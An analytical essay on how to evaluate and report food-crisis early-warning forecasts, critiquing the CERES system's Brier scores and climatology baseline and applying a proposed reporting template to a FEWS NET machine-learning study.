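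CERES rates each country on signs of stress in rainfall, vegetation, conflict, IPC phases, food consumption and cereal prices. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Pedersen set the weights by judgement, drawing on published research and 87 records of past IPC phases. In the paper's worked example, CERES gives a country in Phase 3 with a combined stress index of 0.45 and no other warning signs an 85 percent chance of Phase 3 or worse, 46 percent of Phase 4 or worse and 12 percent of Famine.

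The 12 percent looks too high. If ten countries had these ratings, the forecasts would imply more than one new Famine every 90 days, but the IPC has confirmed Famine in only four countries or territories since 2011.

### A public ledger and a commercial interest

CERES archives every forecast with a time stamp and an identifier, and Pedersen has promised to grade all of them in public against later IPC data. A forecaster who does this can't quietly drop the failures or revise a probability afterwards. For the same reason, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) advises epidemic forecasters to time-stamp their results.

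The paper also states its limitations. The ranges around its probabilities understate the uncertainty, partly because they are calculated as if drought and vegetation were unrelated. One person chose the weights, the test cases and the design. The paper says outside experts will review the weights before the first re-estimation.

Northflow sells subscriptions that fund the system, so Pedersen has a commercial interest in a good score. The code repository, *Calibrated Early-warning and Risk Estimation System*, allows free humanitarian and academic use. University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises* quotes the geographer Weston Anderson, lead author of a 2026 commentary, as saying that early warning needs "transparent methods with proven skill, independent evaluation and human judgment". The ledger would let outsiders evaluate the forecasts independently, provided it includes every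 forecast and its outcome.

### Four events that all happened

The paper tests CERES on four past crises in Phase 4 or 5, which Pedersen selected because their data were complete. CERES has a Brier score of 0.0066, and the paper lists a score of 0.2275 for climatology, a constant forecast of 65 percent, which would give a skill of 0.97. The paper rightly says that the table only checks whether the system behaves sensibly and is not evidence of skill.

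The climatology score of 0.2275 is also wrong for these cases. It is 0.65 × 0.35, the expected score of a 65 percent forecast if 65 percent of the cases were events. All four cases were events, so the forecast was off by 0.35 each time and its score is 0.35² = 0.1225. The skill would then be 0.95. Always forecasting 100 percent would score a perfect 0 on these cases.

A Brier score of 0.0066 on four events is roughly what a forecaster would get by saying 92 percent each time. If that forecaster said 92 percent for every country, and 65 percent of all cases were events, the overall Brier score would be 0.30, worse than climatology's 0.2275. A table of four events can't distinguish CERES from this forecaster, because it contains no cases in which an event did not occur.

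The paper also reports a test on about 17 records that Pedersen set aside from the 87. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen crisis has a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen quiet case, was 0.84, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 1.00. The interval excludes 0.5, the value expected from chance, although the paper calls the result consistent with chance. A better reason to disregard the result is that Pedersen used the same 87 records when setting the weights.

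### The grading rules

The rules compare the forecasts with one pooled climatology for all 43 countries. Suppose half of the countries are in crisis 95 percent of the time and the other half 35 percent, so that the pooled frequency is 65 percent. Someone who always forecasts each country's own long-run frequency, with no information about the coming season, has a Brier score of 0.1375 and a skill of 0.40 against the pooled reference. A better forecaster, whose Brier score is a fifth lower, has a skill of 0.52. Against local climatologies, the two skills would be 0 and 0.20. Hamill and Juras point out that pooling inflates the skill of both good and mediocre forecasts and makes it harder to tell them apart.

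The rules should require 100 distinct IPC outcomes instead of the minimum of 100 forecasts, which CERES passes in three weeks. Collecting those outcomes would take 7 to 14 months, because each of the 43 countries is analysed every three to six months.

Pedersen expects a full calibration analysis to need 12 to 24 months and 2,500 to 5,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. At the IPC's usual pace, those pairs would contain between 86 and 344 distinct outcomes.

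Pedersen also plans to re-estimate the weights as outcomes accumulate. That should improve the forecasts, but each version of the system will need its own score, and outcomes used to set the weights can't also be used to test them.

The first outcomes were due from May 2026, and Pedersen planned to submit a paper with the results in the second half of the year. If CERES has run every week since early March, about 1,160 forecasts for each of its three events had passed the 90-day mark by early December. For most countries, the outcomes of these forecasts can have come from only one or two IPC analyses.

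### The event, the cases and the outcomes

Pollett and colleagues offer a model for a standard report. A panel of 46 experts scored draft items by email over three rounds, rating the importance of each from 1 to 10. The final checklist has 19 items, including the forecasting target, the lead time and a comparison with a simple benchmark. A food-crisis report also needs items on missing outcomes and on cases that depend on one another, which the checklist does not list separately.

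The report should start by defining the event and naming the record used to decide whether it happened. Forecasts for whole countries also need a rule for turning local phases into a national outcome, because the IPC assigns phases to areas. "Phase 3 or worse in Kenya" could mean that one county is in Phase 3 or worse, or that 20 percent of all Kenyans are.

The University of Maryland article reports that in East Africa in 2022, statistically representative data did not show how severe hunger was in some households. Analysts recognised it from reports of debt, livestock sales and the animals' condition. A grader who had used the survey data as the outcome could have marked a correct warning as a false alarm.

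The report should also list the areas, periods and lead times, and give a separate score for each lead time. Pollett and colleagues ask forecasters to justify the lead time. In food aid, the justification is how long help takes to arrive. If shipping food takes three months, a forecast issued one month ahead may score well and still be too late. The report should also specify whether the forecaster issued the forecasts in advance or reconstructed them from old data.

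The pairing rule determines which classification is used to score each forecast. The paper on CERES includes a sample forecast for Sudan, dated 3 March 2026, with an 18.3 percent chance of Famine. The 90-day mark was 1 June. The IPC analysis that found no area of Sudan in Famine covered February to May, so it ended one day too early. If the grader accepts that analysis, the outcome is 0 and the squared error is 0.033. If the rule requires a classification that covers 1 June, the forecast has no outcome until a later analysis covers that date.

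The report should also list, by country, the number of forecasts without an outcome. Bouscaren (2026) reports in *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* that FEWS NET stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, then said it would start again in September. These three countries had 25 percent of the cases and 63 percent of the crises in the test of machine-learning forecasts in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. Without them, the decision-tree model's skill against the country base rates would have been 0.16 instead of 0.04. A reader who saw only the higher figure might credit the model with an improvement that came from the missing data.

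### The scores and what they are compared with

The report should give the base rate, because a Brier score means little without it. It should also give the raw scores of the forecast and of each reference on the same cases. Readers can calculate any skill score from the raw scores but can't recover them from a skill score. The scores need enough decimal places too. In the machine-learning study, TabPFN's skill of 0.20 against persistence on the FEWS NET record comes from rounded scores, and the unrounded ones could give anything from 0.11 to 0.29. For Famine, almost every score would round to 0.00 or 0.01 at two decimal places.

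Every score in a comparison should use the same kind of average. The decision trees in that study have a Brier score of 0.094 when all cases are pooled and 0.10 when averaged over the test windows. This gap may be larger than the trees' advantage over the country base rates, so comparing a pooled score with a window average could reverse their ranking.

The report should state which record and years the climatology comes from, whether it varies by district and season, how much it is smoothed, and the last date of its data. The evaluator should also run the climatological forecast through the same scoring code and report its skill, which should be zero.

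The report should give skill against both local climatology and persistence, because a system that beats only one of them may provide no information beyond the other. For example, where hunger returns every year before the harvest, a system can beat persistence merely by reproducing the seasonal pattern.

A report should give an interval for each difference in scores and state which unit the evaluator resampled and how many of those units there were. For example, "95 percent interval, from resampling 60 country-seasons" is much more informative than "45,000 forecasts".

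A reliability diagram with the number of cases at each forecast probability shows whether recalibration could improve poor skill. The machine-learning study uses the Brier score to assess calibration, but the score also depends on discrimination, so it can't replace the diagram.

Results by country should include the numbers of cases and crises, so that readers can see when a score such as Burundi's −3.8 depends on only a few crises.

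A report of forecast skill should list each Famine separately, because there are too few to average. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) explains that the committee reviews projections of Famine as well as classifications, so each entry can cite a committee decision. Each entry should give the area, the date, the strength of the evidence, and the probabilities that the system and the reference forecast gave at every lead time.

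The list also has to include the warnings that were not followed by Famine. The forecaster could announce in advance that the list will contain every case with a probability above, say, 10 percent. The weights in the paper give a probability of 12 percent to any country in Phase 3 with a stress index of 0.45, so CERES would have to list every such country, and the results would quickly show whether 12 percent is a sensible figure.

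### The template filled in for FEWS NET forecasts

The table applies these items to the decision-tree model's forecasts in the machine-learning study. "Missing" marks an item that the published figures can't supply.

| Item | Published or recalculated result |
|---|---|
| Event and record | Phase 3 or worse in FEWS NET's classifications |
| Timing of forecasts | Reconstructed from old data, with training on earlier periods only; some gaps in price data filled with later values |
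| Areas and periods | Districts in 22 countries, in four-month test windows; the full record covers January 2011 to February 2024 |
| Lead time | Three months; country scores for six and nine months missing |
| Cases | 45,515 |
| Pairing rule | The phase recorded three months after the forecast date |
| Forecasts without an outcome | Missing; the full record has 28 countries, six more than the country results |
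| Base rate | 25.6% overall, from 0.4% in Burundi to 96.4% in Yemen |
| Model's Brier score | 0.094 |
| Pooled base rate's Brier score | 0.190 |
| Country base rates' Brier score | 0.098, using frequencies from the test period itself |
| Brier score of a seasonal district climatology from past data | Missing |
| Persistence's Brier score on the pooled cases | Missing; the window averages are 0.10 for both persistence and the model |
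| Skill against country base rates | 0.04 |
| Skill against persistence | About 0 from the window averages (p = 0.495) |
| Interval and clustering | Missing for the comparison with climatology; the test against persistence treats each window as one observation |
| Reliability diagram | Missing |
| Results by country | Skill from 0.55 in Kenya to −3.8 in Burundi; worse than the base rate in 9 of 22 countries |
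| Famine cases | Missing; the forecasts don't separate Famine from Phases 3 and 4 |

The most serious omission is the confidence interval, because the model's lead over the country base rates is only 0.004. With the rough standard error of 0.006 from the section on sample size, the interval would run from about −0.008 to 0.016. The study's published average ranks are consistent with 18 test windows, so a bootstrap that resampled whole windows would have slightly fewer than the 20 blocks it needs to be reliable.

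More of the table would be blank for TabPFN, which had the better Brier score, because the study gives country results only for the decision trees, which the researchers chose for their later analysis of what drives crises. They published their code and data, so other researchers could calculate most of the missing items, including the reliability diagram and the score for persistence on each case. The Famine list would require a new model, because the present one forecasts only Phase 3 or worse.

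### One result, two summaries

Most readers will see only a sentence or two from the report. Pollett and colleagues recommend a summary in non-technical terms that also explains the uncertainty. Here is a misleading one for the decision-tree model:

> The model forecasts food crises three months ahead with a Brier score of 0.094, half the error of a climatological forecast.

Both numbers are correct, but the climatology is the pooled one, and most readers would assume that the reference was a sensible forecast for each country. An accurate summary is longer:

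> In a test on past FEWS NET data from 22 countries, the model's three-month forecasts of Phase 3 or worse had a squared error about 4 percent lower than always forecasting each country's base rate, a difference that could be due to chance. The forecasts were about as accurate as assuming the latest phase would continue. They did worse than the base rate in nine countries, and the test did not cover forecasts of Famine.

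Headline accuracy figures should also be reported with a baseline. The abstract of *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security* reports "an overall high accuracy of 78%" for FEWS NET's projections. A reader can't tell from that figure how much the analysts contributed, so a useful summary would also give the 76 percent accuracy of persistence.
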